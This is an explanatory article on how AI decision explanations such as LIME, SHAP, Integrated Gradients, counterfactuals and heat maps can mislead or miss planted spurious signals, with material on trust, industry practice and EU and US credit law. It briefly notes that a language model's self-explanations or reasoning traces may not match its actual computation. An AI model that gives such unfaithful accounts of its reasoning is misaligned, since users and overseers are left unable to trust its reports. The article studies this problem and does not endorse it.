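# Why explanations of AI decisions can miss bias and error, and what trust in AI products requires

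## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what is it meant to show?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI system's decision that the system itself or a separate method produces afterwards. Banks, employers and hospitals use models that have learned from past records to predict who will repay a loan, suit a job or have a disease, and many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a very small neural network (a model built from layers of simple numerical units) to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and even that network had 941 adjustable weights. Research on explaining such systems is called explainable AI, or XAI. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as a short points-based scorecard,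 that is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its actual computation without a separate explanation.

Take an invented loan refusal. The applicant earns £30,000 a year and missed one credit-card payment last year. A lender's model gives the application a risk score of 70 out of 100, and the lender refuses anything above 40. The lender could attach any of these to the refusal:

| Kind of explanation | What it might look like here |
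|---|---|
| Local approximation (LIME) | For applications close to this one, low income and the missed payment raise the score; long employment lowers it slightly |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Missed payment +35 points, income +25 points, measured from a comparison score of 10 |
| Gradient | At this income, each extra £1,000 lowers the score by about 3 points |
| Heat map | A scan of the applicant's payslip with the monthly pay coloured red |
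| Counterfactual | With an income of £45,000, the applicant would have received the loan |
| Concept score | Signs of irregular work raise the score for 80% of refused applicants |
| Training examples | Five past loans that did most to raise this score, four of which ended in default |
| Self-explanation | A paragraph from a language model: the income does not comfortably cover the repayments |

Each of these summarizes the model's computation, and the lender's choice of method determines what the summary leaves out.

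### Dividing a decision among its inputs

The most common explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It requires only the ability to run the model. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the application, runs the model on every copy, and gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that reproduces the model's scores as well as possible on the copies that count most. In symbols, it picks the simple model *g* that minimises

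$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the lender's model, *x* the application, *z* an altered copy, *z′* a simplified record of which details the copy keeps, π the closeness weight, and Ω a penalty on complexity, such as a cap on the number of features. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. Altered copies of a text leave out some of the words, and altered copies of a photograph have patches greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum will fit the model's score if it changes in a sharply non-linear way even close to the original input. They also acknowledge that a list of present and absent patches can never explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

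Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's joint earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned them into the explanation method SHAP. The idea is to add the applicant's features one at a time, record how far the score moves at each step, and average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

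*F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* take the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which those in *S*, and no others, come before *i*.

The loan model is small enough to work by hand. Let the comparison applicant earn £45,000 and have no missed payment, and suppose the model gives these scores:

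| Income | Missed payment | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| £45,000 | no | 10 |
| £30,000 | no | 20 |
| £45,000 | yes | 30 |
| £30,000 | yes | 70 |

Two features have two possible orderings, each with weight ½. If income comes first, it moves the score from 10 to 20, a change of 10. If it comes second, it moves the score from 30 to 70, a change of 40. Income's value is the average, 25. The missed payment contributes 20 when it comes first and 50 when it comes second, so its value is 35. The two values add up to 60, the gap between the applicant's score of 70 and the comparison applicant's score of 10.

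Low income alone adds 10 points and a missed payment alone adds 20, but the two features interact, so together they add 60. The Shapley formula splits the extra 30 points equally between them, which gives income 25 points. An applicant who reads "income: 25" cannot tell that, with a clean payment record, low income would have added only 10 points and the loan would have been approved.

The numbers also depend on the baseline, which is the input or set of inputs that an attribution method uses for comparison. If the comparison applicant also earns £30,000, the contribution of income drops to 0 and that of the missed payment rises to 50, even though the model and the application are unchanged. SHAP usually uses a whole population as its baseline. It starts from the model's average output and takes *v(S)* to be the expected output given the features in *S*. Most models cannot run with blanks,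 so the software fills in the missing features with values from other records, often assuming that features vary independently. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because 20 features already give more than a million groups, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the contributions from a sample.

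Lundberg and Lee justify all this work with a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain a decision as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the contributions add up to the model's output, an absent feature contributes zero, and if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, that feature's contribution does not shrink.

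### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and heat maps

A gradient measures how fast the output changes for a tiny change in one input. Gradients are easy to compute for neural networks, but the slope at one point can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. If the input is savings in units of £10,000 and the output is a creditworthiness score, an applicant with £20,000 scores 1, and the slope at that point is zero. The gradient therefore attributes none of the score to savings, although the same applicant would have scored 0 with no savings.

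Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the savings example, with a baseline of zero, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average slope is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives savings an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to *F(x) − F(x′)*, a property called completeness. Software typically approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

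For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline because it gives a score near zero and contains no objects. Loan applications have no obvious equivalent. An income of zero is hardly neutral, since it is itself striking information. The baseline could be the average applicant or the average approved applicant, and the two would produce different attributions.

A heat map is a set of attributions for an image, drawn in colour over its pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues drew one for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, using a photograph of a retina. The edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, so they inferred that the network relied on the boundary. The map shows where the network is sensitive, but a person has to interpret what that sensitivity means.

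Even well-founded methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for each. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire result to the input of 1, because the smaller input determines the output, while the Shapley method attributes half to each input. The researchers concede that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) observe in *Why do explanations fail?* that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, so their outputs should differ even when both are accurate. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for some questions about a model's behaviour, a reader of SHAP or Integrated Gradients may do no better than guess.

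### Counterfactuals, concepts, training data and self-explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed it for people subject to automated decisions, and their own example is a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. The software holds the model fixed and searches for an altered applicant *x′* who reaches the desired score *y′* while staying as close as possible to the real one:

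$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. The result then depends on *d*, the measure of distance. In the law-school example, one student had a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39, and the network predicted slightly above-average results. Wachter and colleagues computed what grade average and exam score would have made the prediction average. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. With a distance that scales each change by how much that feature usually varies, and that favours changing few features, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. For another student, the squared distance gave an impossible grade average of −1.6.

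Several counterfactuals can be true at once. The invented applicant would have received the loan with either a higher income or a clean payment record. A lender that mentions only income is telling the truth but leaving out something the applicant would want to know.

Concept scores measure how a model's output responds to a human idea, rather than to a pixel or a column of data. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called TCAV and illustrated it with stripes and zebras. An analyst runs pictures of striped things and some random pictures through the network and records the activity of one of its layers. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets of recordings, which gives a direction in the layer's activity that stands for "striped". The analyst then nudges the activity for each zebra picture in that direction. The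 score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which the nudge strengthens the output "zebra". Any random set of pictures will also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from one half. A lender could test the concept of irregular work in the same way, using the files of applicants who do such work, but only if someone had thought to test it.

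Explanations can also run back to the data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a plain question: how would this prediction change if one training example had been missing? Retraining the model once per example would take far too long, so they estimate the effect from derivatives:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

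*L* is the model's error on an example, and the gradients show how the error on the training example *z* and on the case in question would change with small changes in the model's weights. *H* holds the second derivatives of the average training error and accounts for how firmly the remaining data fix those weights. To check the estimate, Koh and Liang retrained a simple classifier of handwritten digits without each of the 500 most influential examples in turn. The estimated and actual changes matched closely. The mathematics assumes a well-behaved error surface that deep networks lack, although the estimates stayed informative on a small deep network. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the technique to text and gives an example a positive score if the model would be less confident without it.

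Language models have added another kind of explanation, the self-explanation, which *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines as a justification that the model produces for its own output. It is the easiest kind for readers to use, because it is written in ordinary sentences and they can ask follow-up questions. But the model generates it the same way as any other answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the stated reason matches the computation behind the decision. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, is similar and raises the same doubt.

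### One decision or the whole model

Most of these methods give local explanations, which cover one decision. A global explanation, such as a concept score, covers the model's behaviour as a whole, or at least across a whole class of inputs. People can easily generalise from local explanations without noticing. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat photographs whose heat maps both highlight the ears, one more brightly than the other. The two maps do not establish how much ears matter to the network's recognition of cats in general. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to address this problem with a procedure that selects a small, varied set of decisions for a person to inspect. The limits of local explanations are serious for detecting bias, because discrimination is usually a pattern across many applicants. Wachter and colleagues argued for explaining individual decisions, but thought that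 large-scale statistical analysis would probably be better for uncovering systematic bias.

### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that earlier research had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. In the paper's worst case, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but inaccurate explanation of how the model reached it.

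People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by reading it. Anyone who knew the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it, so readers who rate explanations as good or bad are measuring plausibility. An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

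No explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, because a complete and exact account would be the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models and kinds of input. Researchers can sometimes do this because they already know which features a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten features per decision, and it recovered more than 90% of those features. Researchers usually do not know which features a large network uses, so they cannot check its explanations this way.

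### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) ties both to a "contract", a specific behaviour that the person counts on. A loan officer might trust a model to rank applicants accurately but not to treat ethnic groups alike. On this account, trust also requires risk, so a survey about a task with nothing at stake does not measure it.

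They call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, changing how good the model is, and measuring trust again. If trust doesn't change, something else was causing it, perhaps an attractive screen design.

Reliance is a behaviour, which *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines as a human decision or action that takes an AI's recommendation into account. People can rely on a system they don't trust, as when an officer who distrusts the risk score follows it because the bank's rules require it. Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong; accepting wrong output is overreliance. By this measure, an explanation succeeds if it makes people trust a bad system less, and Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues count justified distrust among the proper aims of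 explanation.

### Where the hope came from

The demonstration that made LIME famous produced that kind of distrust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs they had hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The snow was a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task.

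They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

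The result is striking, but the test was small and favoured the explanations. Both errors shown to the students already suggested that snow was the cause, and nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw the explanations. No comparison group looked at the pictures again without explanations. Snow is also easy to recognise and name in a photograph.

The same paper gives a less staged example. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. Its accuracy on new web pages about the two subjects was 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned-up data scored lower on the held-back posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69%). People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, could usually pick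 the better classifier from the explanations, whereas choosing by the usual test score would have led them to the worse one.

The US government began funding this work at about the same time. DARPA, the US military's research agency, formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and funded four years of research from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The briefing for prospective applicants covered explainable models, the interface that would present the explanations, and the psychology of explanation (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). A programme update lists questions users would want to ask a system, including why it did something, when it fails and "When can I trust you?" (Gunning, 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). The stated aim was systems that could be "understood and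 appropriately trusted by end users" (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*). The word "appropriately" rules out trust for its own sake. By the end, at least one funded team had grown cautious, reporting that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often hold on to them (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*).

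Two promises about explanations emerged in these years. The first is that a bias or error hidden by accuracy figures will show up in the account of how the model decided. That requires explanations faithful enough to include the fault, and readers who can recognise it without being told what to look for. The second is that explanations help people accept a system's good advice and reject its bad advice. A faithful explanation could still fail at that if it is equally persuasive in both cases. The value of either promise also depends on who receives the explanation, since an engineer looking for a defect, an applicant deciding whether to appeal and a regulator examining a lender need it for different purposes.

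## Who needs explanations of AI decisions, and for what?

For the invented loan refusal, SHAP attributed 35 points to the missed payment and 25 to income. If a single late payment seems to count for too much, an engineer at the lender could treat those numbers as a reason to inspect the training data. The applicant wants to know whether the lender's record of a missed payment is right and what would have changed the result, but can't learn either from the numbers.

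Jessica Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compares such differences in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. She takes engineers' aims from a 2018 survey by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, deployers' aims from an overview of DARPA's programme, and the aims of governance from a Royal Society briefing.

| Domain | What explanations are for | Whose input counts |
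|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Checking results, controlling the system, improving it, discovering new patterns | Engineers |
| Deployment | Giving the system's rationale, marking its strengths and weaknesses, predicting its behaviour, helping people work with it | Users |
| Governance | Giving users confidence, guarding against bias, meeting legal requirements, preserving people's say in decisions | Wider communities |

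People in all three domains want assurance that a system does its job, but their needs conflict over whether it should change. Engineers expect to keep altering a model, whereas a user who has learned when to rely on it, or a regulator who has approved it, needs it to behave consistently. The domains also differ over who has power. Engineers want control of the system, and an explanation could serve every aim in the first two rows without giving the affected person any say. One document per domain is weak evidence of what a whole profession wants, but the list makes it possible to ask which aims organisations pursue in practice.

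### Explanations for the people who build the model

Newman draws on two interview studies. The larger, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), is based on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, described how explanations were working in practice. Newman's figures cover only this second group.

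Most explanations went to the engineers who had built the model. Of eight deployed uses the paper lists, five served engineers and the rest served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people the decisions affected.

One company's experience shows why engineers valued explanations. It had trained one model to detect smiles in videos of drivers and another to detect raised cheeks. Heat maps showed that both models relied mainly on the mouth, because people who smile usually raise their cheeks too. This was a fault only in the cheek detector, and the engineers could recognise it because they already knew which part of the face each model should use. But they found no useful way to combine the maps across 100 million frames, so it was hard to look for errors at scale.

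Another company explained credit-risk models for financial institutions. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values to check that a model relied on the features a person would use. The company found that LIME's results often did not fit human intuition. Judging explanations this way favours the plausible ones. If a model has learned something its builders would not expect, a faithful explanation should look odd, and an analyst who distrusts odd explanations may discard it.

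Customer-support staff could also use these Shapley values to answer questions, for example by saying "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Applicants did not yet see the explanations directly. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow, and the most influential customers were often outliers who affected everybody's premium.

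Bhatt and colleagues found further obstacles to giving the public explanations. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, because an explanation can leak information about the model or its training data. Many organisations also had no way of deciding why they wanted an explanation.

### Explanations for the people who use it

In the other study, *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all working on different products. Only 37.5% of the products explained individual decisions. The interviewees reported their users' needs second-hand and all worked for one company, but their examples are concrete.

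Their users generally wanted explanations they could act on. In a tool for managing supply chains, the reason for a predicted delay determined the next step, since users could do nothing about the weather but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Users of a clinical system wanted to know how it extracted information from notes so they could adapt how they wrote the notes. People analysing natural resources already reasoned by analogy, so similar past cases helped them more than a list of weighted features.

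Before the interviews, Liao and colleagues wrote a bank of questions that existing explanation methods could answer, along with basic questions about a system's data, output and performance. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the bank's categories covered 124 of them. Even within those categories, users asked questions the researchers had not anticipated. They wanted to know how large the training sample was, what was missing from it and whether it represented important subgroups, none of which can be learned from an explanation of a single decision.

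Providing explanations also conflicted with other goals. Doctors did not want interruptions to their workflow, and product teams worried about trade secrets and legal exposure. The teams often hoped that explanations would persuade reluctant users to adopt a product. Liao and colleagues distinguish this from helping users trust the product as much as it deserves. One designer had modelled a medical tool's explanations on the way a doctor searches the literature, and reported that "the black box kind of disappears". Doctors may find such an explanation easy to accept even if the system does not work that way.

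### What has changed since

Companies have become more formal in how they explain AI decisions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products. In studies published before 2022, staff typically improvised explanations with little guidance. Since 2023, studies have more often described set requirements and internal audits, and some staff in healthcare and finance are now explicitly assigned to design explanations with domain experts. Practitioners still misread or mistrust the results of explanation tools. Most of the studies relied on interviews, so the improvement is partly a change in what practitioners report.

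There is less evidence that explanations now reach the public, or that anyone checks whether they help. In a survey of researchers and practitioners in *Position* (2026), 70.6% used feature attribution and 44.1% evaluated explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, but only 11.8% had run user studies. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers and product staff at nine news organisations. None of the organisations reported using explanation algorithms, although one interviewee thought their engineers probably did. Three had internal dashboards that helped engineers discuss article recommendations with editors. One engineer recalled only one enquiry, from a student, in the first year of a recommendation system. Readers have little at stake in a list of suggested articles, so their lack of interest is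 weak evidence about whether people refused by a bank want explanations.

Developers tend to write explanations suited to other developers, even when they mean to write for the public. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, gave 194 graduate students, most of them with some work experience in software or data science, a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs. The students had to explain the model to the nurses who would use it and the patients it would screen. In the first of two experiments, 98% of the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the photograph, but almost half included nothing about what the highlighted areas meant. One student printed a row of raw SHAP values.

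The researchers judged that about 88% of the explanations required knowledge of machine learning. In the second experiment, students lost marks if they ignored a written policy on explanations. More students then met the policy's formal requirements, but their explanations were no easier to understand. The researchers made these judgments themselves, and a trial with patients might have produced different figures.

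One of the better explanations named the disease, warned that it could cause blindness and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. The clinicians Nahar and colleagues consulted preferred to give patients little more than the result, the next step and someone to contact. This kind of explanation may be exactly what a patient needs, but it contains almost nothing about how the model reached its result, so it would not help an engineer find an error.

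### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. Under Article 15, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 generally lets them demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force, so scholars argued for years over whether the right existed.

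The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her uncreditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed trade secrecy protected the rest.

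The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can contest the decision. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" and be concise and intelligible. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the case, says it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

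In the terms used earlier, the court requires an explanation to be both faithful and easy to understand. Most applicants probably couldn't understand a table of Shapley values, and a clearly written paragraph could still be wrong.

Many companies buy a score from an agency and make the final decision themselves. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, cites the same court's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Under that ruling, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the buyer "draws strongly" on it.

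Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers cases where a person makes the final decision. It applies to high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. Article 86 depends on that classification, so a refused borrower may not yet be able to rely on it in December 2026.

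US law on credit is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific main reasons or offer to provide them on request. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, but it need not explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant.

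Regulation B's official commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the reasons behind a score. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. These two baselines can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had less information about the decision in his case than a refused borrower has. The judge who sentenced him to prison had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept secret how it weighted different factors. Loomis could check the information that went into the score, but not how COMPAS turned it into a prediction, and he argued that this violated his right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed and allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the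 score did not determine the sentence and the judge received written warnings about the tool's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Newman argues that explanations cannot secure trust without testing and accountability, and sees a gap in accountability in this case.

### When the explainer has something to lose

The engineers with the cheek detector all wanted to find the fault, but a lender and an applicant who suspects discrimination don't share an aim. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations suit the engineers' situation but fail in the applicant's.

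They start from the purposes behind the law. People can use an explanation to contest a decision, or to do better next time, only if it is true. But a complicated model has no single correct measure of how much each feature contributed, so several explanations are defensible. The lender chooses among them knowing that the applicant may use the explanation against it. The lender can therefore pick one that is hard for the applicant to challenge, and still say nothing false.

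Bordt and colleagues show how much choice there is in explaining a decision. They applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person, and the methods differed markedly on which of the 12 features mattered. On a standard dataset of German credit records with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. The choice of model also matters. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another.

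In a simple artificial example, switching the comparison for one person from their own group to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. A lender that expected a complaint about its treatment of low earners could likewise compare the applicant with someone whose income was equally low, which would make income seem not to matter.

Competition for reputation does little to protect refused loan applicants from misleading explanations. People learn to trust a human expert's explanations over many encounters, and an expert who misleads them risks losing that trust. A refused applicant may deal with the lender only once, and so have little chance to learn whether its explanations are reliable.

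Bordt and colleagues argue that having outsiders examine the explanations does not make them useful either. To check whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner must be able to submit cases and see the decisions. With that access, the examiner can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups, and no longer needs the lender's explanations. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how much such tests can establish.

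This is a strong argument against regulators relying on explanations that companies supply. It is weaker for individuals, who usually cannot query the model. An imperfect reason still gives them something to contest. If a rejection letter cites a missed payment that never happened, the applicant can prove the mistake with a bank statement, without needing to know exactly how much the payment counted. Wachter and colleagues defended counterfactuals partly because they give people grounds to challenge a decision. A stated reason also commits the lender to a claim that a court can later compare with the model.

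The Austrian case supports both sides. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score showing that the customer had very good credit, yet the actual assessment had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw this contradiction as one of several clear signs that the agency's information was false. So even a bad explanation helped the customer, but she could not establish the truth from it. The court-appointed expert wanted the formula, the value the agency had assigned to the customer on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. Another Austrian court had ruled in her favour in October 2019, and more than five years later judges were still deciding what the agency had to disclose.

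Such reasons are least useful against discrimination. An applicant whose letter cites insufficient income can check the income figure but cannot tell from the letter whether the lender approved other people who earned the same.

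## Can explanations uncover a bias that nobody suspects?

A refused applicant sees one decision, but an engineer at the lender can run the model and produce explanations for thousands of decisions, which should make hidden faults easier to find. In the successes described so far, however, the engineers who caught the cheek detector and many of the students who judged the wolf classifier already had a good idea of what to look for.

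Suppose the invented lender bought its records of past loans from two banks, and the bank with more defaults typed postcodes without a space. A model could learn to treat the missing space as a warning sign. An engineer who suspected this could add the space to a few applications and see whether their scores changed. Without that suspicion, an engineer would have to notice the problem in the explanations.

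*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment based on this difference between known and unknown spurious signals. In its hypothetical scenario, an engineer receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images.

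### Models with planted faults

Adebayo and colleagues created models with known faults by altering the training images so that a meaningless signal predicted one of the classes. The signal was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a background blur. They class the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible. The models had to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray (the "bone age" task), grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, or tell ten dog breeds apart. In the bone age task, the researchers added the tag to images of children who had not reached puberty.

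The researchers then checked that each model had taken the bait. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the affected class, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to that class. This is the spurious score:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = \Pr\bigl[f(x \text{ with signal } c) = j \,\bigm|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's chosen class for image *x*, *c* is the signal, and *j* is the class that the signal predicts in training. A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The score tests the model directly, without an explanation method, but only someone who already knows which signal to test for can use it.

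### What the heat maps showed

Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network. The researchers compared pairs of heat maps using an index of visual similarity, and read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Unrelated natural images score below 0.005.

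They made three comparisons:

- **Known signal detection** uses a faulty model and images that contain the signal. It compares the model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the signal, so a high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** uses images without the signal and compares the maps of a faulty model with those of a normal one. It stands for an engineer who does not know the signal and sees only clean images. A high value is bad, because the faulty model then looks like a healthy one.
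- **False alarm** uses images with the signal and again compares a normal model with a faulty one. A high value is bad here too, since the engineer could conclude that a normal model relies on the signal. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for a faulty model.

These are the results for bone age:

| Measure | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
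|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Known signal detection | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

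All four methods pointed to the tag reasonably well on tagged images, but none did so for the blur, even though the models relied on it heavily. The exact blur figures are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison under a different name.

Because of the false alarms, a highlighted tag was no evidence that a model used it. Normal models, which ignored the tag, still produced maps that partly highlighted it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models were, on average, more similar to the ideal map for a faulty model (0.76) than the faulty models' own maps were (0.71).

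The cause-for-concern figures fit the paper's pessimistic conclusion less well. For three of the four methods, the similarity on tagged-model bone age maps was only 0.35 to 0.39. By the researchers' own scale, the faulty model's maps looked clearly different from a normal model's, even on images with no tag. But the knee engineer has only one model. To see the difference, she would need a clean model for the same task, which she could then use instead. Adebayo and colleagues also don't report how similar the maps of two normal models are to each other, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between training runs. The blur gave even lower values, but those maps did not point to the background at all, which shows that a map can differ from a normal model's without hinting at what is wrong.

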